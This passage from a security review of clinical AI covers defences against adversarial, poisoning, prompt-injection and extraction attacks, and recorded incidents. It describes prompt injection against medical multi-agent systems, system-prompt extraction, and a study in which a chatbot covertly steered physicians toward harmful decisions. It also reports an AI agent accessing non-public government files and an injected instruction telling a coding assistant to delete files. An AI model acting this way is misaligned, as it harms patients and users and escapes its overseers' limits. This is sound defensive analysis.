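Many defences have looked good until somebody ran an adaptive test. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against evasion, all from a single conference, and got past six completely and one partially. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the same pattern for defences against backdoors, poisoning and membership inference. They also attacked 12 recent defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against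 most of the 12. Two of them had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

A short test can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an automated attacker that learned from each reply as it tried to extract secrets from a model's hidden instructions. After 25 rounds, it had not fully broken any of the defences. Given more time, it broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, always in under 300 rounds.

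A successful adaptive attack shows that the defence can fail. When testers find no way through, the result covers only what they tried in the time they had, so the record should state who they were, what they knew and how long they tried.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Adversarial training reduces the loss on attacked images instead. With the symbols used earlier for evasion, the developer chooses the weights that minimise the average of:

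the largest loss(f(x + d), y) for any d with size(d) ≤ e

At each step, the software searches for a harmful change d to each training image and trains the model to give the right answer for the changed image. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues used this method on mammograms, chest X-rays and lung ultrasound in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025). For the X-rays and ultrasound, they set e at about the point where an ordinary model's accuracy began to fall, which suits an experiment better than a threat model.

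*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent figures on the drawbacks of adversarial training. The researchers trained models on five medical image tasks and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at e = 4/255. Under attack, ordinary models got almost nothing right, while adversarially trained models scored between 57% and 74%. But adversarial training took about ten times as much computing and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. On tissue slides, accuracy without any attack fell from 88.6% to 76.1%, so a laboratory that was never attacked would get roughly 12 extra errors in every 100 slides.

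Mouton and colleagues explain the loss by showing that medical images contain patterns that help a model, mean nothing to a person and can be reversed by tiny changes. Adversarial training discourages the model from using these patterns. This also helps when there is no attacker, because the patterns tend to fail when image quality changes. On artificially degraded retinal scans, the adversarially trained model scored 60.9% and the ordinary one 27.7%. A developer who worries more about new scanners than about attackers might therefore still choose adversarial training.

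The images in that experiment were only 32 pixels wide, so the percentages may not hold for a full-size X-ray. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy after adversarial training of a model used to assess the quality of CT scans, so the loss isn't inevitable. A developer has to measure any loss on the actual product.

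### The skin-lesion experiment

Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report an attack and several defences. They trained a ResNet-50 network to sort skin lesions into five classes, using the ISIC 2020 collection of more than 33,000 close-up photographs. For the attack, they poisoned training images with Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong thing. Precision and recall both fell, and the lower recall means that the poisoned model missed true cases that the clean model had found.

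The defence results concern evasion:

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate down 58% | Accuracy on clean images down 12%; training takes 1.8 times as long |
| Distillation (a second model learns from the first one's probabilities) | Success rate down 38%, with less effect on multi-step attacks | Each answer takes 15% longer |
| Adversarial training plus compression and filtering of the image | 72% of attacked images blocked | Accuracy on clean images down 3%, or 11% |

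The last cell has two figures because the paper describes the combined defence both as preserving 89% of the original accuracy, which would be a loss of 11%, and as reducing accuracy by only 3%. These could both be true if the wording is loose and accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. The difference between an 11% loss and a 3% loss is large for a clinic choosing between defences.

Even if the 72% figure is correct, a determined attacker would have a good chance of success. If each altered image had an independent 28% chance of getting through, an attacker who could submit three would get at least one through about 63% of the time. Gerhart and Iyangar do not report an adaptive test, so an attacker who knew about the filters might succeed more often.

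The larger problem is that the experiment did not test the defences against the poisoning attack. Filtering a photograph before diagnosis does nothing to correct a model that has already learned from doctored images. The FDA's draft suggests adversarial training against both evasion and poisoning, but this experiment supports it only against evasion. A developer therefore could not use the 72% as evidence for a defence against data poisoning.

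### Checking images on arrival

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to detect altered images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds a little random noise to an image and runs the model again. The model's answer should hardly change if the image is unaltered. An adversarial change is usually delicate, so noise tends to disrupt it and push the answer back towards the correct one. The detector repeats the test eight times and raises an alarm if the median shift exceeds a threshold.

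Across chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, the detector caught an average of 94.8% of images altered by four known attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. It also did better than an older anomaly detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal training data. The averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer. When failed attacks were included in a separate count for one chest X-ray model, detection fell to 86.1%. Excluding failed attacks is defensible because they do little harm, but a developer should state in the record whether the detection figure includes them.

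Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska assert that nobody could craft an adaptive attack on their method, because the attack would have to survive noise, but they didn't try one. They accept that the detector would be weaker against visible patches, which they expect people to notice. The detector is therefore poorly suited to the designed patch that Finlayson and colleagues imagined on a camera lens.

The 3% false-alarm rate is also a bigger problem than it looks. At PACS-AI's rate of about a hundred jobs a week, a similar detector would raise about 150 false alarms a year. If there were one real attack a year, staff would have to take every alarm seriously to avoid missing it.

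### Certified robustness

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer. *CalCErt* (2026) contrasts this with adversarial training, which can help in practice but offers no guarantee, and describes certification in medical imaging as recent work.

The usual method is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sets out the guarantee: the answer stays the same for every altered image within a radius R of the original. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the radius as:

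R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The noise has standard deviation σ. The share of copies that give the most common answer is p₁, and the share that give the second most common answer is p₂, both estimated cautiously. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a chest X-ray as "disease" and 10% as "healthy". Then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. If the X-ray is 100 by 100 pixels, an attacker who changes every pixel equally can change each by only 0.0032 within that radius, less than one grey step out of 255. Changing every pixel by 8/255 is a distance of 3.1, almost ten times the certified radius. The proof would be valid but would not cover the attack described by a threat model set at e = 8/255.

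Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification typically takes tens of thousands of runs of the model per image, and that training with noise can lower ordinary accuracy. At CathEF's four seconds per video, 10,000 runs one after another would take 11 hours. Lin and colleagues' faster method cuts the computation nearly tenfold, but would still be too slow for a patient with a suspected heart attack. CathEF's developer would also need a version of the proof for models that return a number instead of a class.

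### Hashes and provenance

Hashes are a strong measure against a substituted file, because making a different file with the same hash should be infeasible if the hash function is sound. The developer has to sign the hash or keep it where the attacker can't change it. Otherwise, the attacker can replace both the file and its hash.

If a technician tampers with scans before the hash is computed, the hash can't reveal it. Inspecting the images on arrival may not reveal it either. Gerhart and Iyangar point out that poisoned images can look harmless to people and pass standard validation checks.

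Provenance records fill part of this gap. They show which scanner produced each image, who handled it and when it entered the training set. They can't identify a doctored image, but they narrow down who could have added one, and after an incident the team can use them to remove everything from the same source and retrain. This is a good argument, but it is based on the design of the defence and doesn't provide a detection rate that a developer could quote.

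### Differential privacy

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition of differential privacy. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set O of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

A smaller privacy budget ε means stronger privacy, because adding or removing one patient's record changes the likely results less. This ε is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. The small number δ allows for a rare failure, and it is good practice to keep it below one divided by the number of records.

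Developers usually meet the definition by changing the training steps. For each record, the software works out how that record would move the model's weights and shrinks the movement if it exceeds a fixed length. It then averages the movements, adds random noise and updates the weights.

The formula limits how accurate membership inference can be. If δ is zero and an attacker starts with even odds that a patient was in the training set, seeing a model trained with ε = 1 can improve those odds to at most 2.7 to 1, so the attacker is right at most 73% of the time. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 to 1, which hardly restricts the attacker.

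Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies and found that models trained with differential privacy generally stayed close to their normal accuracy with ε between 5 and 10, but often lost much more near 1. In one study of skin images, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.2% at ε = 10 and to 43% at ε = 3. The mathematical guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak, but real attacks usually fall far short of the theoretical limit, so this level of noise may still be useful. A developer who relies on it needs to test the model with membership inference attacks.

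The choice of starting weights makes a large difference to how much performance a model loses under differential privacy. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers on 591,884 images. With ε no higher than 1, the average AUROC fell by 0.178 for models that started from weights trained on everyday photographs, but by only 0.051 for models first trained on other chest X-rays. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar gap.

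But those other chest X-rays also came from patients, and the guarantee doesn't cover those patients. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected both stages of training, the average AUROC was 0.772 instead of 0.821. A record that gives only the higher figure and "ε ≤ 1" would leave out the patients whose X-rays were used to train the model without that protection.

The guarantee also weakens when it covers several records. If a patient has three X-rays in the set, ε triples for that patient. For 250 poisoned images, ε would be 250 times as large, so differential privacy gives no useful guarantee against the insider in Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer scenario.

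### Filters and privilege limits against prompt injection

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared defences for systems in which several language models discuss a patient's case. They added misleading passages to written medical questions and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong one the attacker wanted. These are results for one such system, built on two different models:

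| Defence | Attack success with Qwen | Attack success with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Markers around the patient's record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| A written warning to the model | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| PromptGuard 2, which flags suspicious records | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Sakib and colleagues' check | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The new check separates a patient's findings, such as test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. A language model then assesses whether the findings support each judgement, and the system answers again with the unsupported judgements removed. Accuracy on unattacked cases stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Sakib and colleagues report that the check still worked against attackers who knew about it and attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the system's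 answer.

The check worked less well when the system had to write its own recommendations. The share of harmful answers fell from 26–33% to 12–20%, depending on the system. The check also relies on the findings being true, so it would probably not help against a forged blood test. Since the experiments used written records, MedGemma's developer would need a separate test for text hidden in an X-ray.

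Deep and colleagues had more success with a filter outside the model. Ordinary code checked each reply for text from the hidden instructions and blocked any match. They counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Their scoring also looked for exact matches, though, so both the filter and the count might have missed a secret revealed in any other form. Several of the authors work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the paper recommends. The filter suits a fixed password, but a developer can't list in advance every wrong diagnosis it should block.

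Privilege limits restrict what a model can do if an injection succeeds. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes CaMeL, a design in which one language model reads only trusted instructions and chooses the actions while another handles outside text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that such designs can offer a guarantee that detectors can't, because the designs prevent untrusted text from reaching the model that chooses the actions.

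The guarantee depends on the software that enforces it. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran each AI agent in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating system kernel with computer-checked proofs. Each agent could use only the tools its compartment allowed. On a standard set of attacks, successful injections fell from 48% to 7%, and the kernel blocked 73% of attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. The model was gpt-4o-mini, which is now old, but the kernel's rules don't depend on the model. The proofs apply to particular configurations, assume the hardware works correctly, and don't cover leaks through timing.

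Alhindi also says that the kernel can't determine whether a permitted action is right. If MedGemma has permission to draft reports, privilege limits could prevent an injected instruction from making it send a patient's file to a stranger, but not from making it describe a diseased lung as healthy, because it is allowed to write reports. The developer should record the two harms separately, with a different measure for each.

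### Rate limits and watermarks against extraction

A rate limit caps how many queries a customer can send in a given period. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (2025) writes this as Rate(Q, t) ≤ B(t), where B(t) is the number allowed. The limit applies to each account, so an attacker with many accounts can send many times that number.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a provider could detect such a group from its queries, using real chatbot traffic mixed with simulated attackers. Monitors that examined each account separately caught essentially none of the campaigns. A monitor that looked for accounts acting together caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. It couldn't distinguish an attacker from a customer who was testing the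 model from several accounts, and Khilar found no usable detector when attackers made up 2.5% of accounts or fewer. Campaigns that escaped every detector gained at most 42% as much ability as an easily detected one.

A hospital product is easier to protect in this respect, because a stranger can't open thousands of accounts for CathEF. A query limit per licensed hospital is a sensible measure, but this is again a design argument, and the right number is uncertain. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of a language model made with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, and found that more queries didn't reliably produce a more capable copy. But the copies started out as capable language models, so someone imitating CathEF from scratch would probably need many more queries than these results suggest.

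A watermark can expose an unauthorised copy only if its signal survives in the copy, a property that *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls robustness. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that hide a signal in a model's answers and found that the signal often didn't survive. One method frequently produced no signal. A developer should therefore check that a watermark appears in a copy before relying on it in a dispute over ownership. A watermark doesn't prevent copying or show whether somebody poisoned the training data.

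### Ranking the support for a measure

These results suggest an order for the evidence behind a measure, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Proof within a stated bound.** Randomized smoothing and differential privacy belong here, provided that the bound covers the attack in the threat model.
2. **Adaptive test.** People who knew about the measure tried to beat it and failed, as with Sakib and colleagues' check on clinical judgements.
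3. **Fixed test.** The measure worked against known attacks, as with the noise detector for medical images. Mouton and colleagues' result for adversarial training is a strong example, because AutoAttack computes new changes for each model it attacks.
4. **Design argument.** There is a good reason to expect the measure to work but no measured result, as with provenance records against poisoning.
5. **No evidence.** Nothing connects the measure to the threat, as with a watermark against poisoning.

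The order reflects how far a reviewer can trust a claim, but a well-supported measure may still achieve little. A proof that covers changes of less than one grey step could protect patients less than adversarial training that has passed only a fixed test. The developer should therefore record the size of the effect as well as the type of evidence.

A measure's rank can also differ between threats. Checking a signed hash has strong support against a substituted weights file and none against scans that someone doctored before hashing. Retraining can lower a rank. If CathEF's developer retrains the model after an adaptive test, the old result supports only a design argument that the new version will resist the same attacks, until somebody repeats the test.

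## Attacks recorded in hospitals and on deployed AI

Developers can use laboratory tests to find out whether an attack works and whether a measure stops it, but not whether anyone carries out the attack in practice. A team with limited time might reasonably want to start with the attacks hospitals actually suffer.

### A decade of attackers

*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, from August 2026, tries to identify which techniques those attackers use most. It draws on ATT&CK, which lists the techniques used by each known attacker group, piece of malware or campaign. The paper includes the 44 (25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns) that at least one reliable source confirmed had targeted health care. It collects every technique listed for each, which gives 1,214 records covering 333 techniques for 2017 to 2024.

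Each of the 1,214 records pairs one entity with one technique, so the total doesn't measure the number of attacks. A group that used a technique against 200 hospitals would add one record, the same as a group that used it once. An entity needed only one health care target for all its techniques to be included, so some records may cover techniques it used only against banks or governments. Four groups (APT41, Magic Hound, FIN7 and Wizard Spider) account for 292 of the records, or 24%.

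The researchers put a technique in their top tier if it meets any of these conditions:

- At least ten of the 44 entities use it.
- At least six use it, and ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for it, meaning kinds of log or record in which a defender might spot it.
- It corresponds to a vulnerability that ransomware gangs have exploited.

Other techniques that three to nine entities use go in the second tier, and the rest go in the third. The top tier has 42 techniques. The most common is copying tools onto the victim's machine, which 22 entities do. Fifteen entities exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server, 12 log in with valid accounts, and 11 send emails with malicious attachments.

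The rule is sensible because it favours techniques that are common or hard to spot, but the researchers applied it unevenly. They print 23 of the top-tier techniques, and three of these meet none of the conditions, according to the figures beside them: web shells (hidden pages that give an attacker control of a server), scheduled tasks, and reading passwords from Windows memory. The text and the table also disagree on some counts. For example, the number of entities that use the Windows command shell is 11 in the text and 17 in the table. The command shell belongs in the top tier either way, but developers should rely on the study for a rough order, not exact numbers.

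The claims about change over time are much weaker because, taken literally, they would mean that attackers had stopped breaking into networks. According to the study, initial access fell from 9.0% of technique use to zero over the period, persistence (keeping a foothold in a system) from 11.2% to zero, and privilege escalation from 7.9% to zero.

The dating method could easily produce these zeros. Each technique gets only the year in which ATT&CK created the entry for the earliest entity that uses it. Suppose ATT&CK added a gang in 2017 that emails malicious attachments. If the yearly shares use these dates, as they appear to, the technique counts towards 2017 only, and another gang that starts emailing such attachments to hospitals in 2024 adds nothing to the 2024 figure. The data include only 15 initial access techniques, compared with 67 for avoiding detection, so initial access would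 run out of new techniques sooner.

The researchers acknowledge that their dates partly reflect the pace of publication, and that quieter attacks lead to fewer reports. They also argue that attackers have switched to stolen accounts. But ATT&CK lists the use of valid accounts not only under avoiding detection but also under initial access, persistence and privilege escalation, so this switch couldn't bring those three to zero. A developer who dropped login security from a threat model because of this trend would make a serious mistake.

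The study also reports that campaigns lasted 517 days on average. That average covers five campaigns and excludes two that the researchers treat as single events. Including them would lower the average to 369 days. A campaign can have many victims, so neither average measures how long an intruder would stay in one hospital's network.

### From hospital computers to clinical AI

The researchers then extend their ranking to clinical AI. They use 33 cross-references from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which link ATT&CK techniques to similar techniques against AI. They match the other techniques to ATLAS themselves, based on the attacker's general aim. Only six of the 23 top-tier techniques they list have a published cross-reference. They also assign all 333 techniques to one or more of five parts of a hospital's AI, such as the training data, the interface that other software uses to query a model,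 and the model's supply chain.

They conclude from the shared techniques that the same attackers use them unchanged against clinical AI, but they report no case in which any of the 44 entities attacked a clinical model.

The cross-references contain too little information to support that conclusion. In the ATLAS data, each one gives only the number and web address of a matching ATT&CK entry. One links two entries about searching public technical databases. Attackers may well read research papers before attacking either kind of system, but that is not evidence about harm to patients.

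Another problem with the study's supply chain example is its evidence for the threat of backdoored model weights in a public repository. The study cites sixteen entities that, according to its table, obtained hacking tools, but the matching ATLAS entry covers software that attackers get for their own use. MITRE applies that entry, for example, to tax fraudsters who obtained a virtual camera app, and lists compromised models under a separate entry.

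The study still gives a developer good reason to include ordinary intrusion. PACS-AI runs on hospital servers, so an intruder with a stolen password could log in to it much as they could to a billing system. Free detection rules exist for 12 of the 42 top-tier techniques, and these could catch an intruder seeking either patient records or CathEF's weights. The developer needs other evidence about poisoned weights.

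### Recalls and adverse events

If attackers harmed patients through AI devices, some of the harm might appear in the FDA's public databases. In *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) found more than 1,460 adverse event reports for such devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. None of the 13 problems they list is an attack. The most frequent was poor image quality, with 421 reports, followed by 295 reports that didn't name a problem and 103 false negatives.

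These reports could still include an attack that nobody identified as one. In 2024, for example, someone reported that the AI in a heart monitoring system had dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as false. Nothing suggests that this was an attack, but a report of a successful evasion attack would probably read much the same, because the person filing it sees the wrong answer and usually cannot tell why the model gave it.

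Mitra and colleagues' examples of AI device recalls all involved ordinary faults. One affected 126,271 units of a blood glucose system whose app could record the same reading twice. They also found two security recalls of insulin pumps. The first involved the pumps' remote controls and affected more than 90,000 users. The second covered more than 64,000 pumps because someone nearby might be able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery. The pump recalls concerned potential weaknesses, so they are evidence of what an attacker could do.

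*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a critical security flaw led to the recall in November of IntelePACS, a widely used program for storing and viewing medical images. A developer whose model takes images from such an archive can cite the recall as a reason not to trust the archive by default.

Mitra and colleagues also examined 15 AI devices by hand and judged 11 of them open to false data injection, in which an attacker feeds the model bad data through a connected device. For a breast cancer detector, the attacker would use a known flaw in a picture archive server. The group worked from published weaknesses without attacking the devices, and had to guess the type of model in eight of the 15, so the result doesn't show that attacks on all 11 would succeed. It is still a good reason to put connected equipment on the data flow diagram.

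### Attacks on AI products

The July 2026 release of ATLAS includes 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them as exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers, and the other 18 as incidents. The table sorts the incidents by what the attackers did. This grouping is not MITRE's, and some incidents would fit in more than one row.

| What the attackers did | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled, poisoned or bypassed a model, or tried to | 8 | A man wearing wigs got past an automated identity check to claim other people's unemployment benefits |
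| Planted malicious code or instructions in software or models that others download | 4 | Models in a public library gave attackers control of the machines that loaded them |
| Got in through stolen passwords or badly secured systems | 3 | Attackers took over computing clusters that required no login |
| Used an AI service to operate malware | 2 | Malware received its orders through an OpenAI service |
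| Copied a model through its answers | 1 | Three AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to send 16 million queries to Anthropic's Claude |

None of the 68 cases had a medical target, and neither the decade study nor Mitra and colleagues report an attack on a deployed clinical model. Other registers of AI incidents could contain one.

Even the count of 18 incidents overstates the harm. In one, the intruders were researchers who found that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository. In another, an attacker added instructions to an Amazon coding assistant telling it to delete users' files, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.

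The fraud cases are probably the most relevant to medicine. In China, two people bought photographs of strangers' faces, animated them with software and used a virtual camera to show the result to a tax office's facial recognition system. They collected $77 million through fake invoices. In California, a man who wore wigs filed at least 180 false claims and received at least $3.4 million. In both cases the criminals had to get past a model to be paid, and they didn't need its weights to do so.

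Someone trying to get an insurer to pay for a defibrillator would probably start just as crudely, with another patient's angiogram.

The supply chain cases are relevant to clinical AI because its developers use the same components as everyone else. For five days in December 2022, people who installed a preview version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, could also get a malicious package that stole files and login keys.

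The computing clusters ran Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines. Its maintainers say they left out a login on purpose, because customers should run Ray only on a safe network. Attackers exploited clusters on the open internet for at least seven months. DICOM servers with no login also rely on the network being safe.

In the most prominent recent case in health care, an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The portal is an ordinary website, so the case supports including ordinary intrusion in a threat model, but it provides little evidence about attacks on clinical models. It also shows how slowly incidents can reach the public record, since OpenAI took months to disclose it, according to *Australian prime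 minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

### Should recorded attacks come first?

There is a strong case for putting stolen passwords, ransomware and compromised suppliers at the top of the list, because they keep happening. US health care organisations reported 650 breaches last year affecting at least 500 people each, according to the Taiwanese news report *報告揭醫療業 AI 資安缺口* (林, 2026). The attack on Change Healthcare affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. Measures against intruders also protect CathEF's videos and reports.

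The opposing argument is that some attacks are much easier to notice than others. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, whereas someone who wants a false diagnosis has good reason to let it pass for an ordinary error.

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make decisions about anonymised neurocritical care cases with help from a chatbot. Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer each of them towards harmful options in one condition and correct options in the other. Physicians made harmful decisions 49% of the time with the hostile version and 2% of the time with the helpful one. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected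 systematic steering or manipulation.

The experiment's percentages won't apply to CathEF, because a chatbot can give arguments for its advice and CathEF only returns a number. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone has done this to a real hospital, but it is good evidence that a hospital can't rely on its doctors to notice.

The security company Clearwater surveyed 105 health care organisations and found that more than 90% could not fully verify all the AI applications they were running. Only 14.3% could fully check the AI measures of outside suppliers. Clearwater sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the gaps it reported are large.

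How much a record of zero attacks means depends on how likely people are to notice and report each one. Call that chance d. If there have been n attacks, and each is noticed or missed independently, the chance that nobody has reported any is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attack has a 50% chance of being reported, five attacks would make at least one report about 97% likely. If the chance is 1%, it would take about 300 attacks to make at least one report 95% likely. Nobody has measured this chance for clinical models, so the absence of reports is consistent with no attacks or with quite a few.

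Treating a lack of reports as a sign of hidden attacks makes the claim that they exist impossible to disprove. Attacks on models do come to light in fields where people look for them. ATLAS describes a commercial detector of phishing sites, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers who went through the detector's logs found that attackers had altered company logos by hand to get past one of its image models, though other parts of the detector still flagged the sites.

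On balance, the records are a good guide to what a team should work on first. CathEF's developer should secure logins and updates before spending months on adversarial training. But the records aren't a reason to leave evasion or poisoning out of the threat model, because so few hospitals have looked for these attacks.

### What monitoring would settle it

To tell an attack from an ordinary error, a hospital needs to be able to reconstruct what happened. For each angiogram, it could store, outside the archive, a hash of the video made at the scanner, the name of the sender, a hash of the weights file that CathEF used, and the estimate. If an estimate later looks wrong, staff can make four comparisons:

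| Comparison | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|
| The archived video against the hash from the scanner | Someone changed the video after capture |
| The hash of the weights that ran against the developer's own | Someone replaced the weights file |
| The report in the archive against the stored estimate | Someone edited the report |
| The estimate against an ultrasound measurement of the same heart | Ordinary error, drift, poisoning, or an attack before the scanner made the hash |

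If the model makes the same error on many similar patients, the team should look at the training data. If the errors come from one clinic, the team should look at how that clinic produces its images.

Checking a random sample would often miss a careful attacker. If someone altered one examination in 1,000, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including an altered one, and raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 3,000. At PACS-AI's rate, that means checking every job for 30 weeks. Concentrating on cases where somebody gains from the error, such as low ejection fractions that support an insurance claim, would be more efficient.

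Hospitals would also need to report searches that found nothing. If they made all four comparisons on 3,000 randomly chosen examinations and found no tampering, they could be about 95% confident that attackers had altered fewer than one in 1,000 examinations, provided that the comparisons would have caught every case.

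## Interviews and surveys: how practitioners choose threats

Because few hospitals look for tampering in this way, most teams choose threats without knowing how often anyone attempts them. Researchers have asked practitioners how they choose and, in one case, watched them do it. The results are good evidence of what teams notice and leave out, but weaker evidence of which habits lead to a better threat model, because the researchers did not measure how complete the practitioners' work was.

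### Twelve experts and three invented devices

For *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 security experts who work for or advise medical device manufacturers. Companies wouldn't share their real threat models, so the researchers invented three devices, based on real ones with known flaws: an insulin pump linked to a glucose monitor, a surgical robot that a surgeon can control from another site, and a DNA sequencer. Each expert received diagrams of two devices and spent up to 30 minutes on each, thinking aloud about threats and measures. They could use any method they liked.

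The experts' thinking roughly followed Shostack's four questions, but not in order. Some began with a measure. One expert, for example, proposed hardware limits to keep the pump within safe bounds before naming anything that could go wrong. All 12 suggested restricting what each user may do, but only five named the threat this addresses, elevation of privilege. The others may well have had it in mind, but a reviewer can't tell that from the written record alone, so somebody has to add the missing threat afterwards.

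Guides to threat modelling often recommend going through the diagram one component at a time. The experts did this in only six of the 24 exercises. They went through connected pairs of components in one exercise, followed a use case from start to finish in six, and mixed these approaches or had no visible structure in the other 11. Half of the experts changed their approach between the two devices, and all of them said they work in this ad hoc way in their jobs.

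Thompson and colleagues think this freedom helps experts use their experience and follow a problem across the system. That's plausible, but nobody in the study went back to look for gaps, so an expert who never reached a component would not have noticed. This may be partly because the experts worked alone, without the checklists and colleagues they might have at work. A team could discuss threats freely, then go through the diagram once in order.

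### Clinical use cases and patient safety

Eight of the 12 experts used clinical workflows at some point to decide where to look for threats. For the surgical robot, one expert started with the operation, in which the surgeon moves the controls, the robot moves its tools, and video comes back to the surgeon. The expert gave high priority to any component on that path because the robot couldn't do its main job without it. Another expert followed a software update for the sequencer and added a step to recalibrate the machine afterwards, which they might have missed if they had looked only at the update server.

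A use case covers only the components it passes through, so retraining, updating and decommissioning need use cases of their own.

Eleven experts said that patients could be harmed, and some used this risk to set priorities. One said that servers used only for data analysis mattered less because they don't affect what the robot does to the patient. This is reasonable for a robot, but it could mislead a team that builds clinical AI, because poisoned data on a training server can change later diagnoses even though the server doesn't act on the patient directly.

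Only two experts explicitly considered harm to many patients at once, although the FDA asks for a view of such harm. One of them pointed out that an attacker in the manufacturer's cloud storage could manipulate every pump user's data.

The experts agreed that safety mattered but disagreed about where it belonged in the process. Six wanted closer links between the security and safety processes but knew of no suitable method. The most experienced participant considered security and safety one at a time, explaining, "I cannot hold both concepts in my mind at the same time". Another warned that separate teams can meet at the planned points and still misunderstand each other.

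Security measures can also slow a device down. For the robot, one expert suggested checking the authenticity of messages separately, so that the robot could move without waiting for each check. This avoids a dangerous delay, but the robot may act on a forged message before anyone detects it. The safety team should know about that trade-off before approving the measure.

### Why experts stop pursuing a threat

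All 12 experts decided at some point that changes to the device could not remove a threat and that somebody else would have to deal with it. With the insulin pump, for example, several relied on the phone's operating system to keep malicious apps away from the pump's app. One expert said manufacturers had long told hospitals to secure their networks because the device itself could not be made safer. The expert thought manufacturers were changing but still had some way to go.

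Sometimes the experts accepted the threat but gave up on a measure. Only one expert mentioned safer programming languages or mathematical verification of the software. When the researchers asked about this, another listed the obstacles: too few programmers to hire, code from an acquired start-up that would cost too much to change, and managers who don't understand the problem.

The "rabbit holes" in the study's title come from a consultant who wanted to follow certain ideas further than the formal process allowed. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study by Van Landuyt and Joosen, in which people using STRIDE made assumptions mainly to exclude threats and save effort. Thompson and colleagues saw some of this among their own experts. In a finished document, such an assumption can look the same as a considered judgement about the attacker.

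The interviews probably show these experts at their best, because they knew the subject was security and had no product to ship.

### The access attackers have in practice

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems, about 15% of them in health care. They asked what third parties could access and compared the answers with what six widely studied attacks require. One of these attacks, attribute inference, uses a model's weights to work out general facts about its training data.

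| Attack | What the attacker needs | Share of respondents whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
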